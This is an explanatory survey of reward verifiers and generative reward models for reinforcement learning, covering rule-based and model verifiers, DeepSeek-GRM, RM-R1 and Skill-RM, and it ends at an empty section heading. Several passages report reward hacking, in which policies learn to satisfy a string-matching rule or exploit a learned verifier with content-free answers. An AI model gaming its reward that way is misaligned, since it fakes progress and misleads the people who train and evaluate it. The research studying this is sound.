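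Training on other domains readily raised scores on easier tests such as MATH500 and HumanEval, but raised them much less on harder ones such as AIME and the programming test LiveCodeBench. In another experiment, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. Removing the easier problems from the training data raised its AIME score from 15.8 to 21.7 but lowered its HumanEval score from 82.3 to 73.1.

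Training on the mixture matched or beat training on a single domain. The mixture contained all 3,000 of that domain's examples plus 15,000 from other domains, so the result shows that the domains interfered little with one another, but not that mixing is better for the same amount of training.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset averaged 43.3 on 17 benchmarks, compared with 35.4 for the best of three other open models built on the same base model. More than two points of this lead came from one kind of logic puzzle, on which the new model scored 39.4 and the other model scored 1.0. The new model was weaker in mathematics than some models trained on mathematics alone, such as SimpleRL. It scored 77.3 on MATH500, while SimpleRL scored 87.0.

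Separate verifiers therefore work well in a mixture of subjects, but someone has to build each one. Verifying science answers already required a trained model, and answers in many other subjects are at least as varied.

### Why string matching fails on exam answers

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) at Tencent AI Lab and Soochow University trained a single verifier for subjects including medicine, economics, psychology and education. They used two collections of Chinese exam questions, which they translated into English. One had 773,000 school mathematics questions, and the other, ExamQA, had 638,000 college-level questions in at least 48 subjects. ExamQA was originally multiple choice, but the team removed the wrong options so that the policy had to write its own answer.

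The reference answers in the mathematics test set averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in the mathematics benchmarks that most earlier work used. Only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the ExamQA questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check.

The team compared the model verifier with two simple rules. The first gives a score of 1 if the reference answer appears word for word in the response, and 0 otherwise. The second gives partial credit for shared words using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

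One ExamQA question quotes Laozi's claim that a sage can know the world without leaving home, and asks what is wrong with this view. The reference answer is that the view "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". A response ending with "Laozi rejects practice as the main basis of knowledge" would be a fair paraphrase of the reference, while one ending with "affirms the decisive role of practice in understanding" would mean the opposite.

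| Final answer | Exact text | Shared words | Model verifier (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | 0 | 3/14 = 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Opposite claim | 0 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 0.05 |

The exact-text rule rejects both answers, so the policy learns nothing from the difference between them. The shared-words rule is worse because it rewards the wrong answer almost four times as much as the right one. In Su and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with the shared-words rule did worse than those trained with the exact-text rule on both sets of questions and with all three training algorithms. A model verifier can instead compare the meanings of the answers.

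### Training the 7-billion-parameter verifier

A large general-purpose model can already compare an answer with a reference. Su and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, agreed closely with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.86 on mathematics and 0.88 on the other subjects. But running a model that large on every response makes training expensive, so Su and colleagues trained a smaller model to reproduce its judgments.

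They took 20,000 questions from each collection and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them by reinforcement learning. The policy wrote four responses to each of the 40,000 questions, and the 72-billion-parameter model judged whether each response matched the reference, giving 160,000 judgments without human labels. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these judgments to create the verifier. Because the policy was improving while it wrote the responses, they varied in quality and sometimes had messy formatting, much like the responses the verifier would later judge. The team left the 40,000 questions out of the later experiments.

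The verifier receives the question, the reference answer and only the last line of the response. It outputs yes or no without writing any reasoning.

### Reading a soft reward from token probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. A binary reward uses only the verdict, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A soft reward uses the verifier's confidence in that verdict. If $p_1$ is the probability of yes and $p_0$ the probability of no, the reward is

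$$r = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{if the verdict is yes,} \\ 1 - p_0 & \text{if the verdict is no,} \\ 0 & \text{for any other output.} \end{cases}$$

If the verifier puts nearly all its probability on these two tokens, $p_1$ and $1-p_0$ are almost equal, and the reward is the probability of yes. For an answer with $p_1 = 0.8$, a randomly drawn verdict would give a reward of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. The soft reward is always 0.8, which is the same average without the randomness, and it distinguishes a doubtful match from a clear one. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, it also has a fixed zero point, because 0 means a confident rejection on every prompt.

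The gain from soft rewards depended on the subject and the algorithm. In the multi-subject test, replacing binary rewards with soft ones raised accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, and from 28.1% to 30.0% with RLOO, which compares each response with the others for the same prompt. With REINFORCE++, accuracy was 29.1% with binary rewards and 29.0% with soft ones. In mathematics, soft rewards gave slightly lower accuracy with all three algorithms. Su and colleagues suggest that the verifier's probabilities are close to 0 or 1 for most mathematical answers, so they add little to its verdicts.

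### More data helped the verifier and hurt the rule

Su and colleagues then increased the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000, using RLOO and binary rewards. The table gives the policy's accuracy in percent. Before training, accuracy was 43.4% in mathematics and 15.0% on the multi-subject test.

| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, verifier | Multi-subject, rule | Multi-subject, verifier |
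|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 40,000 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 80,000 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

With the rule, multi-subject accuracy fell at every step and ended only two points above the untrained policy. A rule that merely missed some correct answers at random should slow learning but not undo it. More likely, the policy learned to satisfy the rule without improving its answers, for instance by including many phrases that might appear in the reference. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to confirm this.

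The verifier had an advantage in these comparisons because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both labeled its training data and graded the final answers. If the verifier had copied some of Qwen's errors, a policy that exploited them would also have scored well in the test. The close agreement with GPT-4o makes it unlikely that such errors explain an 18-point gap, but they could explain some of the smaller gaps.

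In the 2026 conference version, Su and colleagues emphasize that a 7-billion-parameter policy beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by 8.6 points. But the larger model had not been trained on these exams. Fine-tuning the small model directly on the reference answers, without reinforcement learning, was enough to score 23.1% on the multi-subject test, compared with the larger model's 22.6%. The comparison with rule-based rewards is better evidence for the verifier. On two other datasets, policies trained with the verifier also scored about ten points higher than those trained with the rule.

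### General-Reasoner: questions from the web and a smaller verifier

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the project from which Yin and colleagues took their web questions and verifier. The team started with about five million instructions that an earlier project had collected from the web, went back to the original pages, and kept questions with a human-written answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then selected about a million questions whose short answers could be verified. A second Gemini model attempted each question eight times, and the team dropped questions that it always or never answered correctly. They also removed mathematics below university level, because mathematics would otherwise have dominated the set. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects from physics and finance to the humanities.

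Ma and colleagues also used Gemini's attempts, together with its verdicts on whether they matched the reference, to train a verifier with only 1.5 billion parameters. Unlike the Tencent verifier, it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict of true or false. In one of their examples, the reference answer to a physics question is 4.9 J and the policy's answer is 4.9 N·m. The rule-based check rejected this answer, but the model verifier correctly accepted it, since a newton-meter of work is a joule.

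The reward is −0.5 if the program cannot find a final answer in the response. A correct answer earns

$$1 - 0.05 \times \min(10, |\ell_{\text{ref}} - \ell_{\text{ans}}|),$$

where $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ and $\ell_{\text{ans}}$ are the lengths of the reference and of the policy's answer. An answer that differs in length by four units earns 0.8, and one that differs by ten or more earns 0.5. This penalty discourages rambling answers, but it also takes back part of the reward for a correct paraphrase. In another of the examples, the reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr" and the policy gives the same two pressures in a full sentence. The verifier accepts the sentence, but the length penalty would halve its reward.

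Ma and colleagues tested the trained policies on 12 benchmarks. Five cover general reasoning and university subjects, and seven cover mathematics.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | TheoremQA | BBEH | Mathematics (average of seven) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 47.7 | 29.3 | 26.7 | 29.1 | 8.0 | 34.7 |
| SimpleRL, 7B | 51.5 | 24.2 | 29.9 | 38.0 | 11.9 | 48.4 |
| General-Reasoner, 7B | 58.9 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 45.3 | 12.5 | 48.5 |
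| Qwen3-14B-Base | 64.2 | 45.9 | 36.5 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 49.9 |
| General-Reasoner, 14B | 70.3 | 56.1 | 39.9 | 54.4 | 17.3 | 58.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter General-Reasoner policy matched SimpleRL, which trained only on mathematics, in that subject and beat it on all five other tests. But Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size trained mainly on mathematics, scored 59.4 on MMLU-Pro, slightly above General-Reasoner.

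Two further experiments help separate the effect of the questions from that of the verifier. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on only the mathematics questions, instead of the full set, lowered its SuperGPQA score by 4.4 points. In a shorter run on a 4-billion-parameter model, replacing the model verifier with a rule-based one lowered the score by 0.4 points on SuperGPQA and 2.0 on MMLU-Pro. The runs differ in model and length, but they suggest that the variety of questions contributed at least as much as the verifier. MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice tests, so they do not directly measure performance on the free-form answers that the verifier was meant to handle.

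### How often verifiers are wrong

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe how both weaken the reward. Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A correct answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the average gap between them is

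$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

In one of the studies, a rule rejected 10.4% of correct answers to MATH-500 problems and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.50. A model verifier can therefore be much worse than a rule at checking short mathematical answers.

Rules reject more correct answers on questions from subjects other than mathematics. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that three widely used rules accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers to General-Reasoner's questions. On mathematics datasets, rules accepted 86% of correct answers on average, and the answers they accepted were almost always correct. The rules also rejected more correct answers when stronger models wrote them. *TinyV* (2025) traces most rejections of correct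 answers to ordinary language in the response or the reference, such as a number inside a sentence.

Among 50,000 answers that Gemini judged correct, General-Reasoner's verifier accepted 78.7% and a rule accepted 22.2%. The sample contained no answers that Gemini judged wrong, so it can't be used to estimate false positives. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested the verifier on 168 answers with human labels, most of them complicated expressions. It agreed with people on 82.7%, and about 17% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Qwen3-4B, a general model without special training for verification, agreed with people on 92.3%, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 95.2%. The team had selected cases on which a rule and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, so error rates on ordinary answers should be lower.

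A verifier that is accurate in one subject may not be accurate in another. *VerifyBench* (2025) reports that the best specialized verifier reached 96.48% in chemistry, but that specialized verifiers tended to reject correct answers and generalized poorly across subjects. General-purpose models accepted more correct answers but were less consistent about rejecting wrong ones. Whether two answers count as equal can also depend on the question and the grading standard. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of $1+3.14$ and $1+\pi$.

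Huang and colleagues reduced false negatives by combining a rule-based verifier with a model-based one. The rule checks each answer first, and the model checks only the answers that the rule rejects. The model can recover correct answers that the rule missed, but it can't remove the rule's false positives and may add its own. On mathematics datasets, the combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rule alone, and almost all the answers it accepted were still correct. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on General-Reasoner's questions, adding General-Reasoner's verifier to the rule raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 41.4 to 45.0. That difference is about seven of 198 questions, so it is weak evidence by itself. In mathematics, adding a small general model to the rule raised the average over six benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3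 and lengthened training by about a quarter.

### Wrong answers that a policy learns to produce

A verifier's error rate on a fixed set of answers does not predict what happens in training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy trained with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Although a policy cannot learn to cause random errors, it can learn to produce a particular kind of wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

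Learned verifiers can accept answers that are empty, evasive or meaningless. Huang and colleagues encountered this after fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to make it more accurate. Among answers that the rule-based check had rejected, the verifier recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its acceptances became more reliable. But after about 450 training steps in mathematics, the policy began to exploit it with content-free answers. The reward rose sharply while the answers got worse according to GPT-4o, which the team used as an independent check. The best policy from this run averaged 55.6, compared with 57.3 with the verifier before fine-tuning. When trained on General-Reasoner's questions with the same verifier, the policy scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4.

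General-Reasoner's verifier showed no sign of exploitation in these runs. However, it accepted 4% to 29% of deliberately misleading or content-free answers, depending on the type, so a stronger policy might find this weakness. xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of the same types. During training, the reward from xVerify stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The Tencent verifier also gives direct verdicts, but the tests did not include it.

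Retraining helps but has not solved the problem. Gupta and Joshi report on a team that searched for content-free answers a judge would accept, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. In ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But when the team searched again, they found new content-free answers that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Another team taught a judge to reject incomplete responses, which reduced its acceptance of known content-free answers to 0.1%, but they did not test it in reinforcement learning, where training could lead a policy to new ones.

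### What a reference answer can and cannot check

Both model verifiers depend on a reference answer, which can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues discarded questions that a weak model "solved" more often than a strong one, because the cause was often an error in the answer key. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which researchers replaced correct references with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked.

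Methods that train without a separate verifier still need someone to supply the correct answer. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) trains the policy to raise the probability of the reference answer after its own reasoning. The method matched or beat verifier-based training on several benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, and saves the memory a verifier would use. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) instead gives graded rewards based on how consistent the policy's answers are with the reference. In both methods, the policy cannot exploit a separate verifier's mistakes to earn reward.

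The Tencent verifier reads only the last line of a response, and General-Reasoner's reads only the extracted answer. A policy therefore cannot raise its reward with a long, persuasive argument, but it also earns the full reward for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning or a lucky guess. A medical response could name the right diagnosis, explain it badly and omit an urgent warning without losing any reward. Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no reference answer, so they need a scorer that works without one.

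## DeepSeek-GRM: a reward model that writes its own criteria

A judge without a reference answer has to work out what makes a response good. That may be tact in a letter of condolence, the validity of each step in a proof, or a warning about a dangerous combination in an answer about medicines. A scalar reward model learns such standards from its training data but outputs only a score. In April 2025, Zijun Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model that writes out its standards before scoring. It has 27 billion parameters, is based on Google's Gemma-2-27B, and judges conversation, safety, mathematics and code.

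### Principles, critiques and scores

The model receives a prompt and one or more responses. It first writes a few principles, which are criteria for that prompt, sometimes with weights. It then critiques the responses against those principles and gives each response a score from 1 to 10, which simple code extracts from the end of the text.

Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. DeepSeek-GRM might write that a good answer warns of bleeding (weighted 50%), suggests an alternative (30%) and is easy to follow (20%). It might then give an 8 to a blunt answer that includes the warning and a 4 to a friendly answer that leaves it out. For a limerick, it would write principles about rhyme, meter and humor.

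The DeepSeek team chose this pointwise format because it works for any number of responses, including just one. The format also makes repeated runs useful, because a generative reward model samples its text and can produce different principles and scores each time, whereas a scalar reward model always returns the same number.

The team first tested whether principles matter. They used Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench with 456 pairs in which the better response is hard to recognize. Without principles, Gemma-2-27B chose correctly in 59.1% of cases. Unfiltered principles raised this to 64.0%, and filtered ones to 68.0%. GPT-4o, a stronger judge, gained less. Filtered principles raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 77.8%, while unfiltered ones lowered it to 75.9%.

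The team kept only the principles that had led to scores matching the correct label. A judge in real use has no such label, so the 68.0% is closer to an upper limit than to an achievable result. *RubricBench* (2026) found a similar gap between judges that wrote their own rubrics and judges given human-written ones, and extra computation during judging did not close it. Writing good criteria therefore seems to be a separate skill, which the DeepSeek team set out to train.

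### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. The first, rejective fine-tuning, teaches the model the format with examples of successful judging. The team took prompts with responses of known quality and had a language model assess each prompt's responses several times. They rejected every assessment that failed to give the best response the highest score. If all the assessments for a prompt were right, they dropped the prompt as too easy. The remaining assessments, about 186,000, went into the training data with about 1.07 million ordinary instruction examples.

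Some prompts were so hard that no attempt succeeded. For these the team used hinted sampling, telling the model which response was best and asking it for an assessment anyway. This produced more correct assessments, but the team saw the model take shortcuts, especially in reasoning tasks. For example, a model that already knows the second solution to an equation is right can praise its derivation without checking it. In the team's ablations, leaving out the hinted assessments hurt performance less than leaving out the unhinted ones.

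In the second stage, the reward model itself takes the place of the policy in GRPO. It writes several assessments of the same responses, and a rule scores each assessment. If $S_i$ is the score that an assessment gives to response $i$, and response $j$ is the one labeled best, the assessment earns

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_j > S_i \text{ for every } i \neq j, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

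If the second of three responses is best, scores of 6, 8 and 5 earn +1, but scores of 6, 8 and 8 earn −1 because a tie for first place counts as a failure. When there is only one response, its score must match its label.

The preference labels thus supply the correct answers, which makes learning to judge a task with verifiable rewards. The reward does not directly assess the principles or the critique, so they improve only to the extent that better principles lead to the right winner more often. The margin does not affect the reward either, so scores of 6 and 5 earn as much as scores of 10 and 1. As with a Bradley–Terry model, this reward does not make a 7 for a poem comparable with a 7 for a program.

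The team gave no separate reward for correct formatting and relied instead on a strong penalty for drift, with a coefficient of 0.08 compared with 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1. With a weaker penalty, the judge's accuracy collapsed on some kinds of prompt.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average over four benchmarks from 68.8 to 69.9. A version that learned to judge without writing principles reached 67.5. When the model started from ordinary instruction training, without the selected assessments, reinforcement learning raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7. Training on the selected assessments first therefore helps, but the model can learn much of the skill from the ±1 reward alone.

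### Adding up the votes

To use more computation, the team samples up to 32 assessments of the same responses, shuffling the order of the responses each time. The final score of a response is the sum of its scores,

$$S_i^{*} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} S_{i,k},$$

where $K$ is the number of assessments. One benefit is a finer scale. When a policy writes 16 responses, a single assessment with scores from 1 to 10 has to give some of them the same score. With 32 assessments, the sum can take any whole value from 32 to 320, which leaves GRPO more differences to learn from.

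Summing also gives a bad assessment as much influence as a good one. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta reward model, to predict whether an assessment has identified the best response. It is a scalar model that reads the principles and the critique along with the prompt and the responses. By default, only the half of the assessments that it scores highest counts toward the total.

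The table shows an invented vote on the ibuprofen question. Response A contains the warning, and response B is friendlier but leaves it out.

| Assessment | Main principle | Score for A | Score for B | Meta reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warning about bleeding | 8 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Medical accuracy | 7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Friendly tone | 5 | 9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | Amount of detail | 6 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Sum of all four | | 26 | 28 | |
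| Sum of 1 and 2 | | 15 | 11 | |

B has the higher plain sum because the two assessments with unsuitable principles gave it high scores. After the meta reward model removes those two assessments, A has the higher score.

Voting cancels errors that vary from one assessment to the next. If nearly all 32 assessments miss the same confidently stated mistake in a response, adding up their scores only makes the wrong result look more certain. The meta reward model can catch some of these cases, but it was trained on the same kind of preference labels as the judge and may miss the same mistakes.

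### Results against other scorers on the same base

For comparison, the DeepSeek team trained a Bradley–Terry model and a pairwise model from Gemma-2-27B, using the same data as far as the methods allowed. Besides RewardBench, they tested the models on PPE and RMB. PPE has one part with human preferences and another with objectively correct or incorrect answers. RMB covers 49 everyday scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness.

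| Scorer | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Pairwise model | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

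With one assessment, DeepSeek-GRM scores slightly higher on average than the two models it is compared with, because it leads both by about 11 points on RMB. On PPE correctness, it scores 6.9 points below the Bradley–Terry model with one assessment and 3.5 points below with 32 filtered votes. The filter raised DeepSeek-GRM's average by 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 from voting. On RewardBench, 32 unfiltered votes brought the model level with a 671-billion-parameter version that had gone through only the first training stage.

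The RewardBench categories show the same weakness. A single assessment was right on 94.1% of ordinary chat, 88.0% of safety, 83.8% of reasoning and 78.3% of Chat Hard. An older Skywork scalar model, also based on Gemma-2-27B, scored 96.1% on reasoning. Its overall RewardBench score of 93.8 may be partly due to test data that leaked into its training set, and it scored only 60.2 on RMB.

The DeepSeek team acknowledged that DeepSeek-GRM lags behind scalar models on tasks with checkable answers. They suggested that a scalar model can pick up hidden features that correlate with correct solutions, while a generative judge has to write out the reasoning that finds an error, and so must reason well. Both a reference answer and longer reasoning helped the judge.

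The team also acknowledged that DeepSeek-GRM needs more compute than a scalar reward model. To score one training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a scalar model would need 512 short passes, one per response. DeepSeek-GRM with 32 votes would have to write 1,024 assessments, each covering the 16 responses to one question, if it could handle that many at once. The team pointed out that the votes can run in parallel, so about eight of them would add little delay, but this doesn't reduce the total compute.

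The DeepSeek team did not train a policy with DeepSeek-GRM. They tested it only on fixed sets of responses, none of which came from a policy optimized against it. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), warns that policies can exploit gaps in a rubric or errors in the judging. A policy could exploit both in a judge that writes its own rubric as it evaluates. Later work did train policies with generative reward models, and DeepSeek-V4 serves as its own judge. *EnGRICH* (2026) trained a generative reward model with human-written critiques, then used it to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for 100 GRPO steps. That policy did better on three benchmarks than policies trained with other versions of the judge. The experiment compares only generative judges, so it does not show whether any of them is worth its cost over a scalar model.

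### RM-R1: solving the problem before judging it

DeepSeek-GRM uses the same procedure for a mathematics problem as for a condolence letter. In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge chooses between two procedures, a method called chain-of-rubrics. It first labels the task as chat or reasoning. For chat, which includes safety questions, it writes a weighted rubric, explains the weights and uses the rubric to compare the two responses. For reasoning, which includes mathematics and code, it solves the problem itself and checks the responses against its solution. This solution substitutes for the missing reference answer, but it is only as reliable as the judge's ability to solve the problem.

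The team, mostly at the University of Illinois, trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on about 72,000 preference pairs. They began with distillation on roughly 8,700 written judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts and chose the wrong response in about a quarter of them, mainly on harder chat tasks. The team gave those cases to OpenAI's o3 along with the correct choice and asked for a corrected judgment. This is hinted sampling again, with the same risk that the justification is made to fit the answer. The team then trained the models with GRPO, using a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one.

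The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent as the team added each element to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and task labels | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
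| With distillation as well (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone brought 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. Each of the other elements added 0.6 or 0.7, which, without repeated runs, is weak evidence for the team's conclusion that every element is indispensable. Labeling the task raised the reasoning score by 2.1 points, and reasoning is where one would expect it to help. Distillation then recovered most of the loss on ordinary chat but lowered the reasoning score by about a point.

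Another comparison better shows whether the written reasoning helps. The team trained the same base model on the same pairs to name the better response without reasoning first. This model scored 90.9 on RewardBench, the oldest of the three benchmarks, almost as much as RM-R1. The gap was much larger on the two newer benchmarks. The model scored 65.9 on RMB, compared with 73.0 for RM-R1, and 75.4 on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style, compared with 79.1.

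RM-R1 did improve on DeepSeek-GRM's weak point. The 32-billion-parameter model from the table beat a single DeepSeek-GRM assessment by 11.4 points on RewardBench's reasoning category and by 1.2 to 4.8 points on the other three. Another version, which started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, reached 91.8% on RM-Bench's mathematics questions, where the best earlier model had 73%. Some of the advantage over DeepSeek-GRM must come from the base model, since RM-R1 used Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-GRM used Gemma-2, and the team did not train both methods on the same one.

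One of the team's examples shows both the value and the limits of a better rubric. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without distillation weighted relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30% and clarity at 30%, and chose a bare list of eleven symptoms. RM-R1 put accuracy first, at 40%, and chose the response that the label marked as correct, which gave seven symptoms with explanations. But part of its medical argument was wrong. It criticized the list for including vision loss, which it called untypical, though vision loss is a recognized complication of the disease. The list also included jaundice and swollen hands and feet, two classic signs that the winning response lacked. The ±1 reward cannot detect such errors when the verdict matches the label. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) is about correct verdicts with faulty reasoning.

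RM-R1 also gave up the pointwise format and compares responses in pairs, so a developer would have to convert its verdicts into scores before using them in GRPO. RM-R1 reported no policy training. It argued that the judge would add little delay if the policy writes its next batch of responses while the judge works on the current one. If each takes a minute, a step lasts one minute instead of two. But the policy would then write each batch before learning from the previous one, and the judge would still need its own processors.

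### Skill-RM: criteria from a library

Untrained judges have improved a great deal since 2025 simply because language models have. *Skill-RM*, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026), therefore leaves the judge's weights unchanged and gives it better materials, packaged as an agent skill. This is a folder with a main instruction document and further files that a model opens only when it needs them. The folder holds general criteria, principles that rank correctness above style, warnings about typical biases, rules for combining evidence, and a sandbox for running short Python programs.

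The judge starts with the prompt and the responses and can answer immediately. If the verdict depends on an exact constraint or a calculation, or if the decision is close, the judge can load the skill, open the files it needs and run a check. For example, if the prompt asks for exactly 200 words, it can count the words in Python. It then returns a verdict with a short reason. A language model helped draft the files, and the team selected and edited them and finalized them before testing.

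The next table gives scores for Qwen3.5-27B as the judge and for the best scalar model in the comparison. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench, with four responses to most prompts.

| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| Judge alone | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| Judge with Python only | 82.7 | 88.7 | 79.5 | 83.6 |
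| Judge with all files pasted into the prompt | 77.7 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| Judge with the skill | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 86.2 |
| Judge with the skill and material for each question | 86.0 | 91.5 | 89.7 | 89.1 |

As a skill, the files raised the average for all four judges the team tried, which had 9 to 122 billion total parameters. Pasting the same files into the prompt did harm. A general reward model that carried every domain's standards in one long instruction would run into this problem.

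The gain over the scalar model is only 0.6 points, even though the judge is more than three times as large and may take several turns to reach a verdict. The team also switched off the judges' extended reasoning in all of these runs, so the comparison doesn't show whether the plain judge would have caught up with longer reasoning or with voting like DeepSeek-GRM's.

The last row of the table includes extra material for individual questions, such as evidence for the right answer or a checklist of constraints. This material helped most on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct, so it works much like the reference answer that a model verifier receives. It did not help a 9-billion-parameter judge, perhaps because that judge was less able to find and apply the relevant parts.

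The Alibaba team also retested a 32-billion-parameter RM-R1. It scored 56.1% on JudgeBench, almost 25 points below the untrained Qwen3.5-27B. Judges saw each pair in both orders, and one that always chose the first response would have scored zero. On a benchmark for ranking responses by how well they follow instructions, RM-R1's rankings had a correlation of 0.05 with the correct ones, compared with 0.41 for the plain Qwen3.5 judge and 0.52 for the same judge with a skill for this domain. RM-R1's special training for judging had not kept it ahead of a newer general model, and its high scores on older benchmarks had not carried over to these tasks.

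### Training a policy with the skill

Chen and colleagues at Alibaba then used the judge to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, starting from the Tulu 3 model as it was before preference training. The judge split each instruction into constraints, checked each one, and usually scored the response by the share it satisfied (0.75 for three out of four). The policy's average score on three instruction-following tests rose from 37.0 to 45.9. VerIF, an earlier method that combines rules with a model verifier, reached 44.7 using the same prompts, and the finished Tulu 3 model scored 45.1.

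A second experiment separates the effect of the skill from that of the judge. The judge compared each new response with a fixed one from the starting model, and the reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Policies trained this way averaged 40.7 with the plain judge, 43.1 with Python added, and between 44.4 and 45.6 with six variants of the skill. The best variant put the checking information for each instruction directly into the prompt instead of leaving it in a file, so the lesson about pasted material doesn't hold in every setting. Fixed comparisons also become less useful as the policy improves, because GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt once all four responses beat the fixed one.

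When the judge's output was invalid, the team gave the response a reward of 0.5, which they intended as neutral. In GRPO, 0.5 is neutral only if it happens to equal the group's mean reward. If three responses receive 0.9 and the judge fails on the fourth, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.5, and the policy learns to avoid it even if it was good.

Instruction following suits this method well because many constraints can be counted or checked by a program. The experiment did not include prompts, such as requests for advice or creative writing, where the judge would have to rely on general criteria. Running the judge took 16 GPUs, twice as many as training the policy. Someone also has to maintain the skill by hand, and the instruction-following skill was separate from the general one used on the benchmarks.

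## RM-OPD: combining mathematics, code and safety judges into one

Skill-RM keeps each domain's standards in files that the judge can open. Training can instead build the standards into the judge's weights, but then every domain changes the same weights, and progress in one can undo progress in another. To address this problem, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, then had all three teach a single student. Each judge has about 7 billion parameters. It reads two responses, writes a critique and names the better response.

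### Adding domains to the training mixture

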